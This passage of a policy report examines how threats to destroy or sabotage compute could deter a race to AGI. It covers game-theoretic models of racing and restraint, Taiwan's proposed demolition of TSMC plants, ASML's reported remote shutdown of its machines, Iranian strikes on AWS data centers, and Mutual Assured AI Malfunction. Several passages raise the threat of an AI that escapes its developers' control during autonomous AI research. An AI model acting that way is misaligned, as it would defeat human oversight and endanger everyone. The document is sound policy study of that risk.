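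*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) avoids the circularity by letting each player choose, before the game, a commitment device whose action depends on which device the other has chosen. In the race, a suitable device would hold back if the other state has chosen the same device, and race otherwise. If both states choose it, each gets 3. A state that chooses anything else faces a racing opponent and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Commitment is voluntary, since each state can still play the original game without committing.

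More generally, the theorem shows that conditional commitments in any two-player game can support every feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. Game theorists call a permissive theorem like this a "folk theorem." It shows that good agreements are possible, but not that the players will reach one. In the two-step game, peace meets the theorem's conditions, but so does an attack followed by surrender, because a determined challenger can limit the defender's payoff to −40.

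The original theorem also assumes away much of what makes the problem hard for governments. Its commitment devices are binding, and each can respond to the other side's actual commitment rather than its announcements. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* points out that earlier work on such commitments relied on mutually transparent computer agents and assumed complete information, neglecting what players know privately. It adds devices that reveal private information only if the other side's commitments meet certain conditions, and proves that this can lead to efficient agreements under suitable conditions. A state could then disclose its true capabilities or costs only to a rival that commits to something in return. But this requires even more transparency than the original theorem, and a government can hide a weapons program or change its mind in ways that an inspected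 computer program cannot.

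## What must be true for a destruction threat to stop a technology race?

A nuclear threat punishes the use of weapons that both sides may own for decades, whereas a limit on AI would forbid building the weapon at all. Hunter Ash, a commentator who rejects the case for stopping AI progress, thinks this difference ruins the comparison with mutually assured destruction. For people who fear artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks, he writes, "Making it and 'firing' it are the same action." *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes his argument to dispute it. Ash is right that the timing changes. A submarine that survives a nuclear attack can retaliate a day later, but a country that learns a day late of its rival's superintelligence may find that the rival can already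 protect itself. A threat of destruction therefore has to take effect while the rival is still building.

The gain from winning may also be permanent. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did and still built a deterrent, but Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country only months behind on AGI might never catch up. He concluded that any arms control agreement would be unstable near superintelligence, because breaking out of it would be too easy and too tempting.

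The source of the danger also differs. A state that starts a nuclear war suffers because its victim retaliates, whereas an AI that escapes its developer's control could ruin both countries without any retaliation, whichever of them built it. Formal models of the race give conflicting results on whether such a danger would make governments careful.

### When restraint can be stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models a race in which each of two countries chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that gets AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower one has a chance *x* of less than half of being first. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added risk of catastrophe.

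Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3. The table shows one country's expected payoff for a small and a large value of *c*.

| Own choice | *c* = 10, rival at baseline | *c* = 10, rival accelerates | *c* = 30, rival at baseline | *c* = 30, rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60 | 34 | 60 | 14 |
| Accelerate | 66 | 50 | 46 | 30 |

When *c* is 10, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, so both countries accelerate and get 50, although both would get 60 at the baseline pace. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is 30, a country that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too. Mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are then both equilibria, which makes this a coordination game. The threshold value of *c* between the two games is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is 16 here. This is how much a country gains, before counting the risk, by accelerating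 while its rival does not.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Restraint is then easier to sustain if the countries profit from slower progress in the meantime and if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. When arrival is unlikely, a country that abandons restraint can expect many rounds of punishment. By the same reasoning, cooperation weakens as AGI gets closer, because fewer rounds remain for punishment.

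The LessWrong post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that the race already looks more like the second game, which it calls a stag hunt. If neither side builds, each gets 0. A side that builds alone gains *W* if it keeps control of its AI and loses *L* in a catastrophe if it doesn't. If *r* is the chance of losing control, building alone is worth (1 − *r*)*W* − *rL*, which falls below zero once *r* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *L*). In the post's examples, this threshold is 10 percent if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. Ash had claimed that deterrence would need a risk "well north of 50%", which holds only if catastrophe is no worse than winning is good.

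How bad it would be to lose to the rival does not affect this crossover point. A state deciding whether to break a mutual pause compares winning with pausing, because it doesn't expect to lose to a rival that has paused. Losing matters when the state expects the rival to build, because then building is always better. The author accepts this and says verification and assurance are the hard part of an agreement.

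A reader objected that winning might be as good as catastrophe would be bad, since the victor could use the resources of the universe for its own values. The reader added that a leader who expects to die of old age may value an AI that could prevent it. Nobody can measure the ratio of *L* to *W*, and it could differ between two members of one cabinet. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) makes a more modest claim that is easier to defend, which is that the situation is not clearly an arms race because going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish country.

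Both models treat the rivals as equals. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) give one state a lead in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. They assume a winner that raced causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time, while one that paused to make its AI safe never does. They chose the 15 percent figure by judgment, drawing on surveys of researchers, whose answers vary widely.

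Their formulas show how much a lead matters. In a winner-takes-all race where the state ahead in capability is very likely to win, equal rivals will each keep to a mutual pause once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. A leader with an 88 percent chance of winning when both choose alike will keep to a mutual pause however mild the catastrophe, because it expects to win anyway. The laggard will do so only if catastrophe is more than about 3.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. When that ratio is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". A destruction threat would then be needed mainly against the weaker state, which has the most to gain from cutting corners.

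### When the catastrophe cancels out

A harsher result comes from Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which first appeared in December 2025. Tan, a finance scholar, asks how valuable a prize must be before a state acts first. He compares the AI race with a nuclear standoff. In the nuclear case, let *V* be the value of a successful first strike, *I* the cost of launching it, *D* the loss if the enemy retaliates, and *p* the chance that the strike disarms the enemy. Striking is worth *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*. Waiting is worth about zero, because nothing happens if neither side strikes. The state is indifferent when the prize equals

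*V\** = (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*) / *p*.

With *I* at 10 and *D* at 1,000, the prize must be worth 1,020 to justify a strike that has a 50 percent chance of disarming the enemy. If the chance is 90 percent, a prize of about 122 is enough. Survivable forces deter a strike by keeping *p*, the chance of disarming the enemy, low. The prospect of retaliation deters because a larger *D* raises the prize needed to justify a strike.

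For the AI race, *p* becomes the chance that the first AGI deployed stays under control, and *D* the loss from catastrophe. The state that deploys first again expects *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*. But the state that waits now expects −(1 − *p*)*D*, because its rival deploys and the same catastrophe may follow. Both states lose the same amount in a catastrophe, so that term cancels. If the winner takes everything, setting the two expected payoffs equal gives *V\** = *I*/*p*.

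| Chance *p* | Prize needed for a nuclear first strike | Prize needed to deploy AGI first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,020 | 20 |
| 0.9 | about 122 | about 11 |

Doubling *D* to 2,000 would raise the nuclear figures to 2,020 and about 233 and leave the AI figures unchanged. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". Suppose the prize is worth 500 and *p* is 0.5. The first state to deploy expects to lose 260, which is worse than a world without AGI. It deploys anyway because it expects to lose 500 if its rival goes first. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes the same argument and concludes that mutually assured destruction is no longer a deterrent but "merely a baseline condition".

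Tan's result does not depend on the particular equations used. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result with a model in which companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Once the market is large enough, the companies race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

Tan's result depends on what a state expects to happen if it waits. He gives the waiting state a payoff of −(1 − *p*)*D* because he assumes that its rival will deploy. If the rival would also wait, waiting would be worth zero, as in the nuclear case, and *D* would return to the formula. Tan acknowledges that Abraham and colleagues study the decision to start racing, while he studies a race already under way. Their own table also shows his result, since accelerating is better by 16 when the rival accelerates, whether *c* is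 10 or 30. The models therefore differ less in how catastrophe affects incentives than in whether a government can expect its rival to show restraint in return.

Roussel and colleagues avoid the cancellation differently. In their model, a careful state can still win, and the danger disappears if it does. A state's choice whether to be careful therefore affects the chance of catastrophe, which gives it some reason to be careful even when its rival is racing. How reassuring this is depends on whether a state can slow down for safety and still have a fair chance of finishing first.

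Tan's first remedy is to impose a cost only on the state that deploys. He imagines a regulator that collects a deposit and keeps it if the depositor deploys an AGI without a safety certificate. A liability of 100 would raise the threshold at *p* = 0.5 from 20 to 120 under his formula. The liability would have to be twice *D* to make the decision as cautious as a government acting for both countries would want, and Tan admits nobody could pay that much.

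A destruction pact could work like a deposit, which no regulator can take from a great power. A state that broke the limits would lose its data centers, whether or not its AI would have turned out safe. Its rival might lose data centers too, but the state would still weigh its own loss, because it could avoid that loss by complying. In Tan's race, *D* fails to deter because the waiting state suffers it anyway. Sharing a loss does not by itself remove its deterrent effect.

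His second remedy is to share the prize. If the loser receives half, nobody gains by being first. Smaller shares help much less. With the same numbers, giving the loser a quarter raises the threshold only from 20 to 40, and reaching the cautious level requires a share of about 49.5 percent. Threats can also reduce the prize. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that attacking a leader's projects, or threatening to, makes a large lead harder to achieve and so makes racing less attractive.

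### Two conditions for a destruction pact

For a threat to destroy compute to work, a government considering breaking out must expect to end up worse off if it does, and the government it would betray must be willing to carry out the destruction. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model the first government's decision for an agreement that relies on tamper-resistant chips. They set the value of keeping the agreement at 1 and count both defeat and catastrophe as 0. Cheating is worse than keeping the agreement if the value of winning, times the chance of avoiding catastrophe, times the chance that the cheater wins, is less than 1. If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, the agreement holds as long as the cheater's chance of winning is below 74 percent. If winning is worth 2 at the same risk, the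 limit falls to 56 percent.

They add that if the risk of catastrophe is high enough, cooperation is stable however likely the cheater is to win. They give the threshold as 1 divided by the value of winning, or 67 percent in the first example. But their inequality gives 1 minus that figure, or 33 percent, so the agreement appears stable at lower levels of risk than they claim.

In their model, the betrayed side responds by racing. In the model below, it can respond by destroying the violator's compute. The numbers are meant to show how the conditions interact and are not estimates of real stakes.

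Compliance pays a state *v*. A breakout that succeeds pays *W* if the AI stays under control and costs *L* if it doesn't, so with a chance of catastrophe *r* its value is

*W'* = (1 − *r*)*W* − *rL*.

If the other side stops the breakout, both sides lose *K*, because the destruction and the reply to it cost both of them compute. Let *s* be the chance that a breakout is stopped. Breaking out is worth (1 − *s*)*W'* − *sK*, and this is less than *v* when

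*s* > (*W'* − *v*) / (*W'* + *K*).

That is the condition for deterrence. The condition for a credible threat comes from the betrayed side's choice. If it does nothing, it faces subordination, which costs it *S*, or catastrophe, which costs it *L*. Its expected loss is

*X* = (1 − *r*)*S* + *rL*.

If it tries to destroy the violator's compute, it loses *K* for certain and has a chance *f* of ending the breakout. If the attempt fails, it loses *X* as well. Trying is better than doing nothing only if *K* is less than *fX*.

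Take *W* = 200, *L* = 1,000, *v* = 40, *K* = 60 and *S* = 50.

| Chance of catastrophe *r* | Value of a successful breakout *W'* | Chance of being stopped that deters it | Betrayed side's loss *X* | Chance of success that justifies destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | above 62% | 50 | never justified |
| 2% | 176 | above 58% | 69 | above 87% |
| 10% | 80 | above 29% | 145 | above 41% |
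| 15% | 20 | none needed | 192.5 | above 31% |

If both governments think AI is perfectly safe, breakout is tempting and the threat against it is empty, because the betrayed side would lose 60 if the data centers were destroyed and only 50 if it were subordinated. At a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, the threat is believable only if destruction is very likely to work. At 10 percent, both conditions are much easier to meet. Above about 13 percent, a state that expects its rival to comply does not want to break out. Fear of catastrophe therefore makes the threat more credible but less necessary. The pact is most useful at intermediate levels of risk, where governments are worried enough to punish a breakout but still ambitious enough to attempt one.

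This makes warning signs matter more than Tan predicts. He expects a limited AI disaster to hardly slow the race, because a larger estimate of *D* cancels out. Under a working pact, a disaster that raised both governments' estimate of *r* from 2 to 10 percent would halve both the chance of being stopped needed to deter a breakout and the required reliability of the destruction. The results differ because a complying state in this model expects its rival to comply as well.

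The two chances in the table are connected because a side can stop only the breakouts it notices in time. If it always responds, *s* is the chance of detection multiplied by *f*. When destruction works 90 percent of the time, detection must succeed about 64 percent of the time if the risk is 2 percent and about 32 percent if the risk is 10 percent. Real monitoring may or may not achieve these rates. If a violator believes that its victim will not respond, it will treat *s* as zero, however good the detection is.

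### What the conditions depend on

Raising *K* makes a violator easier to deter but gives the punisher less reason to act. At a 2 percent risk, raising *K* from 30 to 60 lowers the chance of being stopped that deters a violator from 66 to 58 percent, but it raises the reliability that the punisher needs from 43 to 87 percent. If *K* is above 69, the punisher would rather accept the breakout. The best arrangement would harm the violator a lot and the punisher little, as with Williamson's hostages. Suppose the violator loses 200 from a stopped breakout and the punisher loses 20. The chance of being stopped that deters a violator then falls to 36 percent, and the reliability that the punisher needs falls to 29 percent.

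Making compliance more attractive avoids this conflict. If *v* were 80 instead of 40, perhaps because the agreement let both countries profit from safe uses of AI, a 41 percent chance of being stopped would be enough to deter breakout at a 2 percent risk. At a 10 percent risk, neither country would be tempted to break out. Neither change would make punishment harder to carry out.

The zero-risk row depends heavily on the assumption that subordination is less bad than losing the data centers, which many governments would dispute. If *S* were 150, the betrayed side would be willing to carry out the destruction even with no risk of catastrophe, as long as it had more than a 40 percent chance of working. Fear of domination can therefore replace fear of catastrophe as a reason to punish. Unlike fear of catastrophe, however, it does not reduce the violator's temptation, so the chance of being stopped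 would still have to exceed 62 percent.

The model also gives the betrayed side only two options, and racing is not one of them. Aarne and Petrie assume that it would race, which is hard to dismiss. Suppose that destruction works 90 percent of the time, and that the betrayed side could catch up and win with some probability, at the same risk of catastrophe. If that risk is 2 percent, it would rather race than destroy as long as its chance of catching up is above about 1 percent. The threshold rises to 31 percent at a 10 percent risk, and to 53 percent at a 15 percent risk. A government that discovers a breakout early may have a fair chance of catching up, and early discovery is also what makes destruction practical. When the betrayed side has little fear of catastrophe, the threat may therefore fail because that side would rather race than carry it out.

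The pact is still useful above 13 percent. As in the stag hunt, a state that would willingly keep a mutual pause may race if it thinks its rival is about to. It would have less need to race in self-defense if it could reliably stop the rival.

### When the two sides disagree about the danger

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the risks identically, and Roussel and colleagues treat the cost of catastrophe as an objective quantity. Both groups list differing beliefs as a topic for later work. Such differences matter a great deal in a destruction pact, because the temptation to violate it depends on the violator's estimate of *r*, while the credibility of the threat depends on the victim's.

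Suppose one government thinks the risk from AI is zero and the other thinks it is 10 percent. Both are tempted to break out. A reliable enough pact could restrain the confident government, because its rival would be willing to punish it. The worried government values a successful breakout at 80 and compliance at only 40, and the pact does not restrain it. The confident government would not punish a breakout, because it would rather accept subordination than lose its data centers.

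If the worried government thinks the risk is 15 percent, the pact can hold. That government would try to destroy its rival's compute if the attempt had more than a 31 percent chance of working. It also no longer wants to break out itself, so the pact doesn't depend on the confident government's threat, which is still empty. An agreement may therefore be more stable when one government is very worried than when both are mildly worried.

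Governments may also think their own projects are safer than their rival's. Suppose each puts the risk at 2 percent for its own project and 10 percent for its rival's. Each is then as tempted to break out as if the risk were 2 percent, so deterring it takes a 58 percent chance of being stopped. Each is also as ready to punish a breakout as if the risk were 10 percent, so the threat is believable. But the threat has to stop breakouts twice as often as it would if both governments expected a 10 percent risk from either project.

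Tan shows how strongly this belief can push a state to deploy in a race without a pact. If a state thinks it would control AGI with probability 0.6 and its rival would with probability 0.5, its extra incentive to go first is 0.1 × 1,000, or 100. That is ten times the cost of deployment in the earlier example. The state would deploy even an AGI with no economic value to keep its rival from deploying one it considers more dangerous. This incentive grows with the size of the feared catastrophe.

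Finally, a violator acts on what it thinks its victim believes. If it wrongly thinks the victim sees no danger, it will mistake a credible threat for a bluff and break out, and the victim's response will leave each side with a payoff of −60. A government may not be able to prevent this mistake by announcing how afraid it is, because a government that is not afraid would gain by making the same announcement, which would make its own threat look credible without giving anything up. A rival therefore has reason to discount such statements and look for actions that would set an unworried government back, such as delaying its own most promising projects.

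## Can a state deter an attack by preparing to destroy its own chip plants?

No two rivals have yet given each other the power to destroy their compute. The closest real proposal concerns chip factories in Taiwan, which makes around 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to the Bangkok Post. Its leading producer is the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021) proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invades.

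"Broken Nest" proposes that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own chip plants as a substitute for the threat of an American war with China, which the paper suggests Beijing is coming to doubt. It cites a Chinese analyst with naval connections who said that China's military aimed to complete a successful invasion in 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 hours to respond. Taiwan could demolish the plants even if American forces arrived late or never came.

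Under the plan, Taiwan's leaders would announce in advance that they will never let an enemy capture the plants. Washington and Taipei would prepare the demolition together, and the United States would arrange to evacuate the engineers who run the plants and offer them refuge. To make the threat believable, McKinney and Harris suggested a mechanism that would go off automatically once someone had confirmed an invasion, but they did not say who would confirm it or how the mechanism would work. They also wanted Taiwan to aim missiles at chip plants on the mainland, and the United States to prepare a ban on chip exports to China.

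One precedent cited for this strategy is Sweden, which threatened to wreck its iron ore mines if Germany invaded during the Second World War. Germany never invaded, but Sweden was also selling it the ore, so it is hard to tell how much the threat contributed.

### Denying a prize and punishing an invader

Destroying the plants would keep China from capturing them and cut off chips that it already buys. Failing to capture the plants only makes invasion less profitable, but losing the chips takes away something China has in peacetime. McKinney and Harris relied mainly on the lost supply, so they called the plan deterrence by punishment. By their figures, only 6 percent of the chips used in China in 2020 came from Chinese plants.

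Suppose, using invented numbers, that conquering Taiwan is worth 10 to Beijing after subtracting the losses from the war and not counting chips. Capturing working plants would add 20, and losing the current supply would subtract 30. Invasion is then worth 30 if the plants survive and −20 if they don't, so Beijing holds back if it puts the chance of demolition above 60 percent. If China did not need the supply, demolition would only deny it the gain from capturing the plants. Invasion would still be worth 10, so the threat would fail even if Beijing were certain Taiwan would carry it out.

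The result depends heavily on what Taiwan is worth to Beijing without its chips. Critics pointed out that China wanted the island long before Taiwan had a chip industry, and Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, stresses how highly China's leaders value capturing it. If conquest were worth 50 in the example instead of 10, Beijing would gain 20 by invading even if every plant were destroyed.

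McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, replied that China has wanted Taiwan for 75 years but has not invaded because the costs outweighed the benefits, and that the plants are now part of that calculation. He cited as evidence Chen Wenling, an economist and former government research director, who called in 2022 for China to seize TSMC. Her remark shows that at least one influential person in China considered the plants worth seizing, but not that the leadership would go to war for them or avoid war to keep them running.

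McKinney and Harris thought no single punishment would deter an invasion, so to the threat of destroying the plants they added guerrilla resistance, wider sanctions and a hint that Japan, South Korea and Australia might acquire nuclear weapons. They also wanted the United States to assure China that it has no plans to support Taiwanese independence. This assurance would make holding back more attractive to China.

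American export controls weaken this deterrent because, as McKinney points out, China cannot lose in a war the chips it already cannot buy. If the controls cut the value of China's supply from 30 to 5, invasion would be worth 5 even if every plant were destroyed. If China also fails to develop substitutes, the plants become more valuable to capture. A pact over data centers would avoid this problem, because a violator would lose its own computing power rather than a supply it buys from its victim.

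### Would Taiwan go through with it?

In May 2023 Michèle Flournoy, a former US under secretary of defense, rejected the idea with "No, no, no". She estimated that it would cost the world economy two trillion dollars in the first year. Other critics objected in The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* that Taiwan's military would need advanced chips for its missiles during a war, and they preferred a chip embargo on China.

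McKinney answered Flournoy that an invasion would do enormous economic damage anyway. That is a fair reply, since Taiwan would have to decide whether to destroy its plants only after China had attacked. But the decision would be hardest in the first hours, when Taiwan might still hope to win and would want its main industry for rebuilding. Once defeat was certain, Taiwan would have less to lose by destroying the plants, but Chinese troops might already be guarding them.

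An automatic trigger would solve the timing problem by removing Taiwan's option to wait, but it would need a definition of invasion. A landing on the main island would be easy to recognize, but China could start with a blockade or seize a small outlying island. If the trigger covered those acts, Taiwan might destroy its livelihood over a crisis it could have survived, and if it didn't, China could use them to improve its position before landing.

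Taiwanese officials did not adopt the plan. In October 2022 the country's security chief said there was no need to blow up TSMC because China could not run the plants without parts from ASML, the Dutch company that makes their most advanced machines. In May 2023 the defense minister said Taiwan would not let the United States "blow up TSMC". McKinney blames a Chinese disinformation campaign, which described an American plot against TSMC and almost always left out that the demolition would follow an invasion. But the campaign had a factual basis, because two American academics had proposed that Washington help plan the destruction of another country's most valuable industry.

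TSMC's position was close to the security chief's. Mark Liu, its chairman at the time, told CNN that "nobody can control TSMC by force" and that a military invasion would leave its factory "non-operable". Liu was predicting that the plants would stop working, not promising to wreck them. His prediction is easier to believe than a demolition threat because nobody has to carry it out. McKinney thinks it would deter China less, since Chinese engineers would probably find a good enough way to run the machines in time, as they did with an older generation of ASML equipment.

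The plan could also strain Taiwan's alliance with the United States. Many Taiwanese have relied on a "silicon shield", the hope that the United States would defend the island to protect its chips. If the United States expects the plants to be destroyed within hours, it has one less reason to defend Taiwan. McKinney and Harris saw an advantage in relying less on American forces, but admitted that Taiwan might be less willing to fight if it no longer expected help.

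China has not agreed to anything, did not choose which acts would trigger the demolition, and has put none of its own plants at risk in return. The debate over TSMC can therefore help show whether a state can make a self-harming threat believable, but not whether two rivals could negotiate matching threats and keep to them.

### Switching the machines off from abroad

In May 2024, the press reported a less destructive version of this idea. Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024) reported that the two companies could disable extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the smallest circuits on chips. Each machine costs more than €200 million, and only ASML makes them. A fuller version of the story in the Bangkok Post cited unnamed sources who said ASML could shut the machines down remotely, through the access it uses for servicing and updates.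 They said ASML had told the Dutch government this when asked about an invasion.

ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. McKinney writes that the Dutch government has practiced using the switch, but the published report says only that the government simulated an invasion to assess the risks. He also reads remarks by Taiwan's technology minister as implying that the shutdown could work over the internet. Neither company appears to have confirmed the switch on the record since. Techzine reported that in June 2026 ASML denied that any of its EUV machines had reached China and pointed out that the machines need ongoing maintenance by ASML employees. That supports the view that captured machines would fail without ASML's help, but it doesn't show that ASML can turn them off immediately.

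If the switch exists, it has advantages over explosives. It could stop all the machines at nearly the same moment, and McKinney thinks it would avoid accidental triggering. That seems too strong, since someone could send the command by mistake, but ASML might be able to undo a mistaken shutdown, while nobody could undo a demolition. Being reversible would also make a shutdown less final, because China could pressure ASML to undo it.

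McKinney also argues that the threat is more credible because a third party, the Dutch, would carry it out. They would not be destroying their own livelihood, and an invading army could not reach them. But ASML still had customers in China in 2024, so Beijing would have had some leverage over the company. This arrangement resembles a pact over data centers more than a demolition plan does, because an outsider can disable the assets, though in a pact the outsider would be a rival acting against the owner, while ASML would be helping the owner keep its machines from an invader.

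The shutdown command also has to reach the machines. Fifteen fiber-optic cables connect Taiwan to the internet, and Chinese vessels have already cut the two that serve Matsu, one of its outlying islands. China could cut the rest before invading, and McKinney considers Taiwan's satellite backup too easy to jam. Machines that stopped working unless they kept receiving permission would avoid this weakness, but then a broken cable in peacetime could halt production. The reported switch also covers only EUV machines. In 2023, the Chinese company Huawei released a smartphone with chips made on ASML's older equipment, so an invader could still find a partly disabled plant useful.

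### Data centers under attack in the Gulf

Iran's war with the United States and Israel has provided the first real evidence of how easily an attacker can disable compute. On March 1, 2026, the day after the war began, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Another drone came down near an AWS site in Bahrain. AWS reported structural damage and disrupted power, according to Fortune (2026).

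AWS groups its data centers into separate zones so that others can take over if one fails. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* reports that the March strikes knocked out two of the three UAE zones at once. A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, and the whole Bahrain region went offline. In September, AWS said it could not restore access to Bahrain or to one of the UAE zones, according to a Reuters story in Khaleej Times, *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026). It had also given up on recovering data that customers in Bahrain had not moved in time.

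By late October the outage had lasted more than seven months, and AWS had promised its next Bahrain update in early 2027. In July, Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain site with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). The region was already offline by then, so a few drones may have been enough to cause the outage. Repairs would probably go faster in peacetime, since AWS was working under repeated attack and the Strait of Hormuz was closed to shipping for at least part of the time.

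The drones may have destroyed few of the computers. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*, a Czech account of an internal AWS document that Business Insider obtained, reports that 14 server racks were out of service and five more were affected at one of the UAE sites. Water from the fire-suppression system leaked into the building, and the cooling failed. If these second-hand figures are right, an attacker can close a data center without destroying most of its chips. A state that had broken an AI agreement might then salvage the chips, but it might not be able to restart them quickly. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* says that the densest AI racks need liquid cooling and that older data centers can't run them without rebuilding.

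Most AWS customers resumed work by moving to other regions, and one company, Careem, reportedly did so overnight. A government that broke an AI agreement could also move its work if it had enough suitable compute outside the other side's reach. The strikes show that fixed, known sites are easy to put out of service, but destroying them stops a breakout only if the violator has nowhere else to continue.

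The strikes are much weaker evidence about deterrence. Iran was already at war, so it did not have to decide whether punishing a broken promise was worth starting a war. Republic World's *Amazon Bahrain Data Centres Damaged Following Recent Iranian Military Strikes* reports that Iran said it was attacking data centers that supported enemy military and intelligence work. Nobody had agreed to a limit on computing, and the UAE and Bahrain had not offered the sites as hostages.

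Iran has since tried to use the danger to change what its neighbors build. In October the speaker of its parliament told governments and companies in the region not to give money, land or energy to AI firms that assist attacks on Iran, or "face our enforcement". Construction on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf has generally continued, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). OpenAI had not signed a lease for its planned share of a huge campus in the UAE by September, but the war may not be the reason.

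Governments and companies have responded mainly by trying to make their compute harder to hit. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports that the UAE is considering spreading the campus across the country and that officials have hinted at underground data centers. Oracle is adding data centers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia but is reluctant to reveal all their locations, an executive said in The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026). A pact that depends on exposed data centers would have to forbid these precautions, and each side would have to trust the other not to take them in secret.

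## Would threats of sabotage deter an AI race without an agreement?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a form of deterrence proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who ran the AI data company Scale AI at the time. They expect that if a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it can succeed. A state that foresees this may decide not to try. MAIM requires no pact to keep data centers exposed to sabotage, because its proponents think they are exposed enough already.

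Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals have reason to fear such a project whether or not its developers keep control of the superintelligence. If they keep control, their country could overpower every other, as the Conquistadors overpowered the Aztecs, and if they lose it, the AI may threaten everyone. The earlier model of a destruction pact included both dangers in *X*, the loss that the betrayed side expects if it does nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues treat subordination as a threat to a state's survival, so they would set the loss from it far above the 50 used there. Even a government that thought AI was perfectly safe would then have a reason to carry out the threat.

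Both dangers are greatest when AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves, rather than assisting people. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) calls this an intelligence recursion. A recursion might start an intelligence explosion that turns a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. People would have little oversight of it, so the developers might also lose control.

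Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that it does because frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. These facts show that sabotage is possible, but they will not deter a government that has never considered it. In early 2026 the RAND political scientist Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, found little sign that either superpower saw the situation this way. American officials assumed that they were ahead and could stay there, and most reports on Chinese experts said they expected a gradual competition.

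### From espionage to missile strikes

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses on an escalation ladder that runs from espionage through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and strikes on data centers to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Like Schelling's series of small penalties, the ladder lets the threatening state begin with steps whose consequences it can bear. It also gives the target a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether milder steps are enough, according to *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, but the essay is part of a series that presents the views of individual authors, not of the whole institute.

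*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends several measures to keep escalating sabotage from leading to war. Each side's readiness to sabotage should be common knowledge, meaning that both sides know of it and know that the other does. A government that discovers a cyberattack on an AI project would then be less likely to mistake it for the start of a general war. States should build large data centers far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. They should use inspections and other transparency measures to distinguish dangerous projects from data centers that serve ordinary customers. Joint off-switches would let rivals halt a dangerous project without attacking it.

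Remote siting also makes the threat more credible, because an attack that kills few people is less likely to provoke ruinous retaliation. A country can move its own data centers unilaterally, but it needs a rival's permission to inspect the rival's data centers or install a switch in them. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that only the more minimal forms of MAIM can do without new treaties, and that the more stable forms include verification and enforcement.

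They also claim that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage, since the risk of losing a project is a deterrent whoever causes the loss. That may be true of the risk in general, but they also expect a rival to learn from early, mild attacks that it has crossed a line, and it cannot learn that from an anonymous attack. The target may blame a third country or its own engineers, and even if it suspects sabotage, it will not know whose demands it has to meet.

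### Acting before the evidence is complete

Under MAD, a state punishes an attack after it happens, but under MAIM it has to stop a rival's project before it succeeds, because afterwards it may no longer be able to punish anyone. Mazarr objects that this inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on each side's secure ability to strike second and not on a constant threat to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is preemption, but reply that critics should not judge it by the standards of retaliation. They also argue that MAD worked even though its assumptions often fit reality imperfectly.

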